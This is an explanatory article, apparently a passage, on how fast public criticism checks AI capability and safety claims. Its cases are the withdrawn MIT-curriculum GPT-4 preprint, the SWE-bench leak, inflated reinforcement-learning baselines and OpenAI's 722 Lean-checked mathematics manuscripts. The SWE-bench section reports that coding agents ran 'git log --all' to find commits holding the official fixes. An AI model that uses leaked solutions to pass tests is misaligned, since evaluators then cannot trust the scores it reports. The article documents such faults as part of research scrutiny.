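# How Rapid Public Criticism Shapes Trust in Claims About AI Capability and Safety

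## What is a rapid critique of an AI claim, and what would count as a correction?

Companies and universities that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems regularly publish claims about them. A capability claim is a statement that a system can do something, sometimes at a stated level, such as fixing most of the bugs in a set of software projects. A safety claim is a statement that a system is or is not dangerous in a particular way, such as that it gives no useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Many of these claims reach the public before any independent expert has checked them. The first check often comes from strangers who rerun the code or look through the test data and post what they find.

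A rapid critique is public criticism posted within hours or weeks of a claim, outside journal or conference review. AI researchers rely on it heavily, largely because of how their field publishes. But it doesn't necessarily correct errors, since a critic can be right and go unread, and a paper can remain unchanged long after specialists have stopped believing it.

### From a preprint to a headline

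Most claims first appear in preprints or company announcements. A preprint is a research paper released before peer review, usually on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators screen papers for topic and form but don't judge whether they are correct. A company announcement is typically a blog post, often with a longer technical report or "system card" in which the company describes its own testing of a model. The evidence in both is usually a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The score measures performance on those tasks under the conditions of the test. It overstates the model's ability if answers or hints reached the model during training or testing, a problem called leakage.

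Peer review comes later, if it comes at all. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, publish mainly at annual conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They submit a paper by a deadline, a few volunteer reviewers score it, an area chair weighs the scores against the authors' replies, and the program chairs accept roughly a quarter of submissions. This takes months. ICLR 2027 closed submissions in mid-September 2026 and expects to announce decisions on 16 December, according to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the first round of reviews. The preprint can be public the whole time. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook permits this but warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may break the rules.

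Here is an invented example of how a typical claim might spread. On Monday a lab posts a preprint reporting that its model scored 90% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The company's blog post that morning calls this "expert-level reasoning". The lead author's thread on X includes only a chart and one sentence, and by evening a news site runs a headline saying that AI now matches scientists. On Wednesday someone downloads the benchmark and posts that a tenth of its questions appear on a public web page older than the model. Conference reviewers won't decide on the paper until winter. Something similar happened in June 2023, when critics found serious flaws in a preprint about GPT-4 and MIT's mathematics and computing curriculum within days of its release.

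*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) gives an example of claims becoming broader between research papers and the press. Several papers reported human-level performance by image-recognition programs. One carefully limited the claim to ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, but others were less precise. The careful wording had little effect on popular articles, which kept describing image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities" despite demonstrations that these networks relied on accidental cues and misclassified photographs of Asian people in red clothes as ping-pong balls.

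### Where the criticism appears

Critics have a choice of venues, and the choice affects how much they can show, how long it lasts and who sees it.

| Venue | Length | Permanence | Usual audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 280 characters on a free account, far more on a paid one | Author can delete at any time | Researchers, journalists, investors, the general public |
| Bluesky | 300 characters a post | Author can delete at any time | Smaller, with many academics |
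| Reddit | Long posts, with replies that readers vote up or down | Authors and moderators can remove posts | Practitioners and students, mostly under pseudonyms |
| Forums such as LessWrong | Essay length | Fairly stable | People who follow AI safety closely |
| Personal blogs | No limit | As long as the owner keeps the site up | Whoever follows the link |
| GitHub issues (public problem reports attached to a code repository) | Usually short and technical | The repository's owner can close or delete them | People trying to run the code |
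| OpenReview comments (posted beside a conference submission) | Word limit per comment | Stay with the paper | Its authors, its reviewers and few others |

Critics tend to announce a problem, such as a leaked test set, in a post on X and link to the evidence in a blog or repository, because a post has little room for proof. Presumably fewer people read the evidence than read the post.

OpenReview, the website where several conferences run their reviewing, is the closest thing to an official venue. ICLR's author guidelines let anyone with an account comment publicly on a submission during the discussion period, though outsiders must use their own names. Nobody can delete a submission after the deadline, even by withdrawing it, so the comment lasts, but it may still change nothing. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a public comment in which Schaeffer argued that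 contrary evidence had been deliberately suppressed in a paper submitted to ICLR 2025. The area chair rejected the paper, but someone more senior overruled that decision, and the conference gave the paper a "Spotlight", a mark of distinction. This is the critic's own account, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that such anecdotes probably have another side.

They are equally critical of social media, where they see "digital frontier justice". They object that nobody independent vets the criticism, that the outcome of an argument can depend on how many followers each party has, and that researchers who do not use the platform never hear about the criticism.

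### Why AI research relies on it

A journal editor can attach an erratum, a short notice of an error, to a published paper. In worse cases, the editor can issue a retraction, a formal notice that the paper is unreliable. Conferences have less continuity because each year's chairs choose a program and then hand over. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach errata, and nothing can compel authors to withdraw. Their paper advocates a conference track for refutations. They acknowledge that it rests partly on personal experience, and they were parties to several of the disputes it describes.

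The NeurIPS rules support their main point, though. The handbook allows authors "minor changes for a short period of time after the conference". NeurIPS also reserves the right to revoke a paper's published status for ethics violations or when no author turns up to present. None of these provisions covers an honest mistake found a year later.

The large AI conferences mostly lack procedures for correcting or retracting published papers, but some publishers of conference papers have them. The ACL Anthology, which hosts papers from the main language processing conferences, has a standing procedure for errata and other changes, and its staff typically process requests in monthly batches (*Requesting Corrections*). PMLR (2023), a series that publishes machine learning proceedings, invites readers of one volume to propose fixes on GitHub with a justification. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*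 (2026) compares retraction records and finds that IEEE, the engineering society, has retracted papers on a large scale since 2019, with the shortest turnaround in the dataset, while ACM, the main society for computer scientists, appears to underuse retraction. Both societies publish conference proceedings, so the conference format does not by itself rule out retraction.

Errata and retractions, where they exist, are blunt tools. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) contrasts them with software, where bugs are routine and get patched. A scientific paper has no equivalent way to show that one section has changed and why. Authors must therefore choose between a note that later readers may miss and a retraction that can damage a career, which gives them some reason to keep quiet about errors.

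Review before publication could reduce the need for later correction, but reviewers are short of time. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020. (A secondary site gives a figure of over 27,000.) The conference had 20,518 reviewers, and the chairs acknowledged that recruiting so many makes it more likely that inexperienced people handle a paper. ICLR (2026) reported similar numbers for its 2026 meeting, with 19,525 submissions and 18,054 reviewers. The only figure for 2027 is unofficial and comes from a Mastodon post by an academic, Hiemstra (2026), who put submissions at 60,000. ICLR has now introduced limits on submissions, and in a post explaining them, its chairs wrote that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer. Some reviewers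 also use AI to write their reviews. Semafor reported that 21% of the reviews at one 2025 AI conference were probably AI-generated.

Acceptance still makes a paper more credible to outsiders. The ICLR chairs say one purpose of peer review is to communicate credibility to people who cannot judge the research themselves but must make policy or business decisions that depend on it. NeurIPS (2026) now asks authors to provide a plain-language summary of up to 150 words for each accepted paper, intended for readers including journalists and policymakers. If an accepted paper is wrong, its claims have the conference's approval and a summary the press can use, while a blog post that points out the error has neither.

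Many of the claims that matter most to the public never go through conference review. Companies can release a model without submitting its benchmark scores or safety testing to any conference, and they often do. Apart from any evaluators the company chooses to let in, most outside scrutiny of those claims comes from public criticism.

Public criticism of published papers is much older than AI. Journals have long printed letters disputing their own articles, usually short, often months late, and accompanied by the authors' reply. PubPeer, a website launched in 2012, lets anyone comment on a published paper, even anonymously, and has become known for exposing manipulated images in biology. Within AI, Drew McDermott criticized colleagues in 1976 for abandoning self-discipline. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* quotes his warning that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone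 else will save us the trouble". A rapid critique of an AI claim differs mainly in timing, since it often arrives before any referee has seen the paper, whereas letters and PubPeer comments follow a publication that editors and referees have already approved.

### Five tests

Suppose a critic posts an objection to a claim. Whether this amounts to a correction depends on five questions:

1. Is the criticism correct?
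2. Is it fast?
3. Does it reach the people who met the claim?
4. Does it change the permanent record?
5. Does it leave people believing the right amount?

Critics can be correct in more than one way. A reproduction reruns the original code and data, and may not yield the published numbers. A replication tests the same claim with new code, data or models. A refutation argues that a published conclusion is wrong or unsupported, even if its numbers can be reproduced. The dispute over "model collapse" was about a refutation. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, warned that AI models would degrade quickly once they trained on the output of earlier models. The critics, some of whom also worked on the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues, accepted that this followed from the set-up, in which each model learned only from its predecessor's output. They objected that nobody would train that way,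 and found little or no degradation when they mixed real data back in. Mathematical claims can sometimes be checked more mechanically, with a formal proof in a language such as Lean that a computer program verifies line by line. Critics can still question whether the theorem in the code is the same as the one announced.

An objection can also be true without affecting a paper's main conclusion. 机器之心 describes a complaint by Jiaxin Pei, of the University of Texas at Austin, that AI reviewers cannot tell a limitation from a fatal flaw; a language model can list a hundred limitations of any paper, however good. Someone else in that discussion suggested asking whether the central conclusion would change if the authors fixed the problem. The rule was meant for conference reviewers, but it works just as well for an online thread listing a benchmark's flaws.

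A critique can be correct without being rapid. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 prominent papers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements the papers had reported. Some of those papers were six years old by then. Schaeffer and colleagues judged that the field had already lost significant time and resources.

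The third question is what share of the people who saw a claim later see its correction, or the correction's reach. For example, Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

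A correction can change the official record without reaching readers. The best figures on this come from science in general, not from AI. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports on a random sample of 400 retracted papers. The scholarly database OpenAlex held 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Even so, 212 of the 400 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210, so the total exaggerates the problem. A late citation might also be there to warn readers, although none of the 24 that the researchers confirmed individually mentioned the retraction. The equivalent step for preprints is withdrawal by the authors or the host. On arXiv, a withdrawn paper carries a notice, but its earlier versions stay readable.

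Sometimes researchers publish a correction but nobody revises the results that depended on the error. An influential 2020 OpenAI paper gave a formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, for how far a language model's output shifts when you sample *n* answers and keep the best. Other researchers used it as an exact equality. Later work showed that it is only an upper bound, so the true shift can be smaller. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether this changes the earlier findings.

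The last test is about calibrated trust, or believing claims in proportion to how often claims of that kind turn out true. People can trust too much or too little. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, announced that papers accepted at NeurIPS the month before cited works that do not exist. Its tool looked up each reference on the web and in academic databases, and Fortune (2026) reported that an employee then checked every flagged one by hand. The criticism was quick, made the news, and seems to have been right about the citations. Its effect on the record was less clear. The Decoder reported that NeurIPS treats invented citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, but *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes computer scientists debating whether to retract such papers or let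 authors fix them. The post puts the count at at least 53 papers, equal to about 1% of the 5,290 in the main track. The Decoder also pointed out that GPTZero was promoting a new product, and that nobody had established whether the papers' findings were any less sound. A reader who concluded from this accurate criticism that NeurIPS research is largely fabricated would be further from the truth than before.

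## How are faults found in AI results once they are public?

GPTZero could check the citations in NeurIPS papers because every paper prints its reference list. Faults in the results themselves are harder to see, and outsiders' ability to find them depends mostly on what the authors released. Readers can search the test data for broken questions and leaked answers, and use the code to check whether the scoring matches the paper's description. Mathematics is the most open case, since a written proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion.

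### Data: the MIT exam questions

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) went online as a preprint on Thursday 15 June 2023. It describes a collection of 4,550 questions and solutions from problem sets, midterms and final exams. It reports that GPT-4 solved all 288 questions in a test set drawn at random from those without images.

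GPT-4 scored 90% on its own, and the researchers then raised the score with a series of prompting techniques. Putting similar questions with their solutions into the prompt as examples (few-shot prompting) brought it to 93%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 95%, asking it to criticize its own answer raised it to 97%, and telling it to answer as various experts in the subject raised it to 100%. The researchers used the later techniques only on questions that had not yet received full marks, so the last ten points came from about 29 questions that GPT-4 had initially failed.

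Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students about to start their final year, saw the paper on Friday morning as it was going viral. By their account, they doubted the method within an hour and the dataset within two. They posted their critique on Saturday. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), a report in the Chinese technology press, reproduces their findings and the code.

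They started by reading the questions. At least ten, about 4% of the test set, could not be answered from the information given. One was described as a variation on "problem 2" but didn't include problem 2. A programming question needed an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have. Another item was a statement with no question. An accurate grader could have awarded at most 278 marks out of 288, or 96.5%, so the perfect score meant that either the model was getting answers from somewhere or the grading was wrong.

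The few-shot examples turned out to be one source of answers. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues had searched their dataset for the questions most similar to the one being asked. But the dataset repeated itself. The students counted 14 duplicates in the test set alone, some identical and some differing by a few characters. In a dataset like that, the most similar question may be the same question, and each example came with its solution. The students wrote a short script to measure the problem. For a question *q* and its three examples *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, it computed

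overlap(*q*) = max over *i* of [ longest shared run of characters(*q*, *eᵢ*) ÷ length of the shorter text ]

An overlap of 1 means that one text contains the whole of the other. Many questions scored very high. The script identifies pairs to check, but somebody still has to read them, since two parts of an exam question can share a long introduction and ask for different things.

The grading also had problems. GPT-4 graded its own answers against the official solution, and a model that makes an error when answering may miss the same error when grading. The released code also used the grades to decide whether to keep trying. For each of three "experts", it tried up to three prompts and then up to two rounds of self-criticism, moving on as soon as the grader accepted an answer, so a single question could have up to 15 graded answers. One of the self-criticism prompts included the statement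 that the model's previous answer was incorrect.

Retrying can raise a score a lot without any improvement in the model. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the grader reveals when one has succeeded. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 60% of the time fails four times in a row with probability 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, so it scores about 97% when allowed four tries. The table gives the same calculation for two other cases. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the grader accepts one in ten wrong answers.

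| Tries allowed | Model is right 60% of the time | Blind guess among four options | Unanswerable question, grader accepts 10% of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 97% | 68% | 34% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 79% |

The true inflation is usually smaller than the formula predicts, because real tries aren't independent and a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a question. Multiple-choice questions, which made up 16% of the test set, are the most affected, since repeated guessing eventually produces the right answer. The last column suggests one way that unanswerable questions could have been marked correct, though leaked solutions could also explain this.

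Retrying is fine when the user can also check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can let a model try ten times and keep whatever works, and researchers often report scores that way, stating the number of tries. But the claim was about meeting MIT's graduation requirements, and a student in an exam doesn't have the answer key.

The students also found a coding error that readers could not have discovered from the paper. The function that asked a question without examples took a description of the expert first and the question second, but the code passed them in the opposite order. GPT-4's instructions therefore began "You are", followed by the exam question, and the expert's name appeared where the question should have been. Some answers may still have made sense, because the model did receive the exam question.

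Finally, the students reran the test without examples and graded the answers by hand, with help from PhD-level volunteers. Of the first 96 questions, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Analytics India Magazine gave the figure as 62.5%, which is 60 out of 96 and may come from a different state of the same public spreadsheet. Even if the 96 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, and the students warned that they had not finished checking the grades. Still, 58% is far below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 without special prompting. Neither figure involves few-shot examples, so leaked examples can't explain the gap, and lenient self-grading probably accounts for much of it.

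Iddo Drori, one of the paper's authors, withdrew it nine days after posting it. The arXiv notice cites a lack of permission to release the data or the model trained on it, and doesn't mention leaked answers or grading. The same day, three co-authors, all MIT professors, published a statement, which Wccftech quotes. They wrote that many co-authors had not agreed to the posting, and that Drori had gone ahead after being warned of problems that needed fixing first. If that is right, people inside the project knew about some of the paper's problems before any outsider saw it. The professors added that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree. The students had been more careful. According to 新智元, Chowdhuri said that a language model might well be able to pass MIT's courses, but that this paper had not shown it.

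### Code: SWE-bench Verified and the weak baselines

Experts had already checked SWE-bench Verified thoroughly before critics found a leak in it. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks taken from real bugs in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, the model gets the code from before the bug was fixed and a description of the issue, then writes a patch. Evaluators then run tests to check that those that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still do.

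The word "Verified" refers to the clean-up of an earlier version, in which some tasks were close to impossible. In an example that OpenAI published, a hidden test required the program to show a warning in the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model never saw. To remove such tasks, 93 software developers reviewed the collection, with three people looking at each task, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its use of the benchmark. They checked that the descriptions were clear and the tests appropriate.

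The leak was in the projects' saved history. Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a system that stores every saved change to a project (a "commit") along with a short message about it. The benchmark set each project back to the moment before the fix, but the copies still contained later commits. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported on the benchmark's public GitHub page that coding agents, which are models that can run commands as well as write text, were finding these commits. An agent could list them by running `git log --all`, and one of them might contain the official fix. The researchers included logs of actual runs, so anyone could see the command and its output. The maintainers rebuilt the task environments without the later history and judged that the leak had affected only a small fraction of runs.

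This was a good outcome for a rapid critique. The report was specific and included evidence, and the people who could fix the problem were reading the page where it appeared. But the fix could not change scores that companies had already advertised.

Models may have seen SWE-bench's bugs, discussions and fixes in training, because its projects are popular and public. One way to check is to ask a model which file needs changing while showing it very little of the project. Models did up to 47 percentage points worse at this on repositories in other languages, such as C#, than on SWE-bench. Memorization of the benchmark's projects could explain the gap, but the models may also just know less about C#.

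In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. It found that 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The scoring program had also misread some of the test logs and passed 79 faulty patches as a result. The two kinds of error move a model's score in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

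OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, but the same leak was then found there. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post, describes experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who found that the newer benchmark's projects also came with their full history and that some models went almost directly to the commit with the solution. This was a year after the public report about the older benchmark, which suggests that documenting a fault in one benchmark does not ensure that the next one avoids it.

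Critics can also check the baseline, which is the score a paper compares its own result against. Suppose researchers train a model with a new method and report that its score on a set of maths problems rose from 50% to 68%. If the original model scores 70% when tested properly, the new method has made it slightly worse. A baseline can easily come out too low by accident. The original model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize, and a little training may teach it only to write answers in the expected form.

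In May 2025 Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu checked the models' scores before training in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Several of the papers reported surprising results, such as improvement from random rewards or from a single training example. The researchers compared these starting scores with those published by the models' developers and with other standardized tests. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low. In some, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly.

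That audit hardly required access to anyone's code. The papers had used open models, mainly from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and in principle any reader could have looked up the models' proper scores, which were already public. The audit undermines the claimed improvements in those papers, but it doesn't show whether the methods would help under a fair test. To find out, someone would have to rerun the experiments with the same prompts and scoring before and after training.

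### Proof: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, all written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the repository included procedures for revising papers and that the company would act on community feedback. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

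The first withdrawals came within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the cause was a single sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. Not every sign error is serious, but some invalidate a proof. For example, if an argument needs two quantities to cancel and one has the wrong sign, they add up instead, and everything that relied on the cancellation fails. Here the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others were withdrawn because they used a construction that depended on it. One of the three was about "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional shapes, a standard testing ground for the Hodge conjecture, which is among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

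The timing doesn't establish whether an outside mathematician or OpenAI found the mistake, since OpenAI may have kept checking its own papers after the release. Nobody can read 722 research papers in a day, so the three known to be faulty reflect how much checking had been done more than how many mistakes there were, and 3 out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate. Mistakes are also harder to count because some papers depend on others. One bad step invalidated three manuscripts, and a different one might invalidate ten or none.

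OpenAI keeps a public change log in the repository, where it announced the withdrawals and recorded 14 revisions to manuscripts that stayed up. This is a better record than the one for the MIT preprint, whose arXiv notice mentions only permissions. Readers can learn that a sign error broke the argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts. Git also preserves the earlier text, so anyone can compare the two versions line by line.

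Checking by human experts is slower and less certain. For example, OpenAI earlier published attempted proofs for all ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. After hearing from experts, the company said at least five were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong, and several others were still under review.

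Formal proof replaces most of this reading with a computation. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics already checked the same way. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that recent AI has made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean. If someone had tried to formalize the argument with the sign error, the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI had warned in its release notes that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

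About 45% of the papers in the release came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Another figure in circulation, 42%, is the share of main results with a formally checked proof. The difference matters because a paper can come with Lean code that proves only a minor step. According to the post, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary that appears in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It had posted the code it had and said it would add more.

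Even a complete formal proof guarantees only that the statement written in Lean is true. Someone still has to check that this is the statement in the title. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed, because no proof of a false statement can pass. A true statement that differs slightly from the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass without warning. The company noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls such a theorem "true and off target".

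An expert can compare a two-line statement with the original in a minute. Some statements are much longer because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the definitions they need. One draft statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 additional lines. Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The Lean statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false, and so impossible to prove.

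An author can also weaken a Lean proof without changing the statement. The keyword `sorry` tells Lean to accept a step without proof, and anything that depends on that step has the same gap. An author can also add a new axiom, which is an extra assumption, or use certain commands that pass part of the checking to a larger, less trusted program. All of these leave traces that a reader can search for, and noze found none in the main files of the ten results it examined. Lean's kernel can also have bugs, and in August 2026 one of Lean's creators published an account of one that could have let a false proof through. These risks are much smaller than those of an unchecked manuscript. Xena sees no reason to expect that the OpenAI proofs will fail the remaining tests, but notes that nobody had yet run those tests on many of them.

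Checking a public AI result can take powerful hardware. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Anyone could in principle have run this check, but this expert needed the company's help to do it.

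Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among the people who know Lean best, support large-scale formalization in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but object to calls to do all of it as fast as possible. They write that doing it badly would be more likely to cause "lasting damage" than merely to waste resources.

A formal proof also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. OpenAI's release made mathematical claims and, implicitly, a claim about the model's capability. It reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, but outsiders can't verify that OpenAI tried 4,000 problems or how much help the model had. The company says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. TechSpot reports that mathematicians objected to assessing discoveries from a system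 they could not examine. This lack of access hardly matters for the theorems, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on its source, but it makes the model's mathematical ability much harder to judge.

In all of these cases, anyone who doubted the fault could check it directly. Three undergraduates could contradict a paper with 15 authors because anyone could read the duplicated questions. Critics also showed that the Erdős problems GPT-5 had supposedly solved in October 2025 already had published solutions, which readers could look up. When the material is private, as when a company tests many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score, critics may suspect the same kind of fault but have no evidence to show.

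## How often are the critics right?

The students who critiqued the MIT preprint were right about most things, and so were the researchers who reported the SWE-bench leak. But those disputes are well known partly because the critics won, so they are a poor guide to critics in general. A fair estimate would require collecting critical posts regardless of how each dispute ended. Schaeffer and colleagues say that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques of published machine learning papers is scarce, and the best count comes from science as a whole.

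### Critical tweets before a retraction

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?*, compared 604 papers published in 2019 and later retracted with 668 unretracted papers from the same journals and year. Papers that end up retracted tend to attract more attention, so the researchers chose comparison papers with similar numbers of tweets. Two of them read 7,188 tweets, excluding any posted after a retraction, and marked those that criticized the paper. They found at least one critical tweet for 8.3% of the retracted papers and 1.5% of the others.

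The retracted papers were about 5.5 times as likely to have drawn criticism, so criticism was informative. The ratio is rough because the percentages correspond to about 50 papers in one group and only 10 in the other. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11.

The absence of criticism was much less informative. More than 90% of the retracted papers in the sample had no critical tweet before retraction, and the sample included only papers that somebody had tweeted about. The researchers began with 2,387 retracted papers, of which 712 had an original tweet before retraction. If 8.3% of those 712 drew criticism, that is about 59 papers, or 2.5% of the full set.

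How much a critical tweet should worry a reader also depends on how common serious faults are to begin with. Suppose that 1 paper in 100 is seriously faulty, and that faulty papers draw criticism as often as the retracted ones did. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 are faulty and about 8 of those get a critical tweet. Of the 9,900 sound papers, 1.5% get one too, which is about 149. A reader who sees a critical tweet is therefore looking at one of 157 papers, of which 8 are faulty, a chance of about 5%. The general rule is

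odds of a serious fault after a critical tweet = odds before it × 5.5

| Share of such papers that are seriously faulty | Chance of a fault, given a critical tweet | Chance of a fault, given none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 85% | 48% |
| 90% | 98% | 89% |

The right-hand column barely differs from the left, so a reader learns almost nothing from the fact that nobody has complained.

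These figures don't measure what share of the critical tweets were correct. The two readers judged each tweet from its text alone and counted doubt, sarcasm and mockery as criticism, whether or not the tweet identified a real problem. Even this was hard to judge. Of the 403 tweets that at least one reader marked as critical, both had marked only 178 before they settled the rest by discussion. Three inexpensive language models did worse when Zheng and colleagues gave them the same task. At least half of the tweets each model flagged were not critical by the human standard. The models often confused criticism of a paper with criticism of the news coverage or of a wider issue. Such confusion may be one reason an earlier sentiment analysis, which the researchers cite, found critical sentiment in tweets about roughly a third of retracted papers.

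### Why retraction is a poor stand-in for error

Journals retract papers for many reasons besides wrong results. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* (Haunschild and Bornmann, 2021) cites a 2012 count of 2,047 retracted papers in biomedicine and the life sciences. Error accounted for 21.3% of them and misconduct for 67.4%, including duplicate publication (14.2%) and plagiarism (9.8%). A plagiarized paper may be accurate. Zheng and colleagues didn't separate retractions by cause, so some of the retracted papers that drew no criticism may have contained no errors.

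Many wrong papers are also never retracted. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) found that retractions among highly cited scientists were more common in the life sciences than elsewhere, and that several disciplines had few or none. The variation suggests that fields differ in scrutiny and in how easily papers can be retracted, as well as in research practices. Retraction counts would be especially misleading in AI, where the main conferences can't compel authors to withdraw papers. Some of the ten or so criticized papers in Zheng and colleagues' comparison group may be faulty ones that no journal has acted on. If so, the critics were right more often than the figures suggest.

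Criticism can also help cause retractions, which creates a bias in the other direction. A tweet that identifies a flaw may reach an editor directly, or an outcry may grow until journalists and influential bloggers pressure the journal. If journals investigate papers partly because people complain about them, complaints will predict retractions better than they predict errors.

Haunschild and Bornmann also compared tweets about three COVID-19 papers with the official reasons for their retraction. People had cast doubt on two of the papers soon after publication. The third was a study of whether masks block the virus, which its authors retracted after eight weeks because they had not properly accounted for their test's limit of detection, the smallest amount of virus it could detect. Haunschild and Bornmann collected 10,875 tweets that mentioned this paper, but only one from before the retraction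 used the phrase "limit of detection". It was posted the evening before, when the news was probably already out. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* describes a smaller check of eight papers that were popular before their retraction. They had a median of 17 pre-retraction tweets each, and none of the tweets was negative.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the reply to it

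AI research has plenty of disputes but no comparable count. Schaeffer and colleagues list several prominent papers that other researchers have contested in public, but they compiled the list to argue for a refutation track, so it consists mostly of criticisms they find convincing. The criticisms also differ in kind. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues criticized a privacy paper that won an award at ICML in 2022, arguing that its method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and that its proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove. Francesco Orabona, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, objected that the core contribution of a 2023 award winner was eight years old, which would make the paper unoriginal but not incorrect.

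A single critique can also be right on one point and wrong on another, as happened in a much-shared dispute from June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers gave the models four puzzles in gradually larger sizes, and took 25 samples from each model at each size. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although they were well below the length limit. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

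In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design. Lawsen originally listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author. The revised version removes the name because arXiv's rules forbid listing a model as an author, but it still credits the model with most of the writing.

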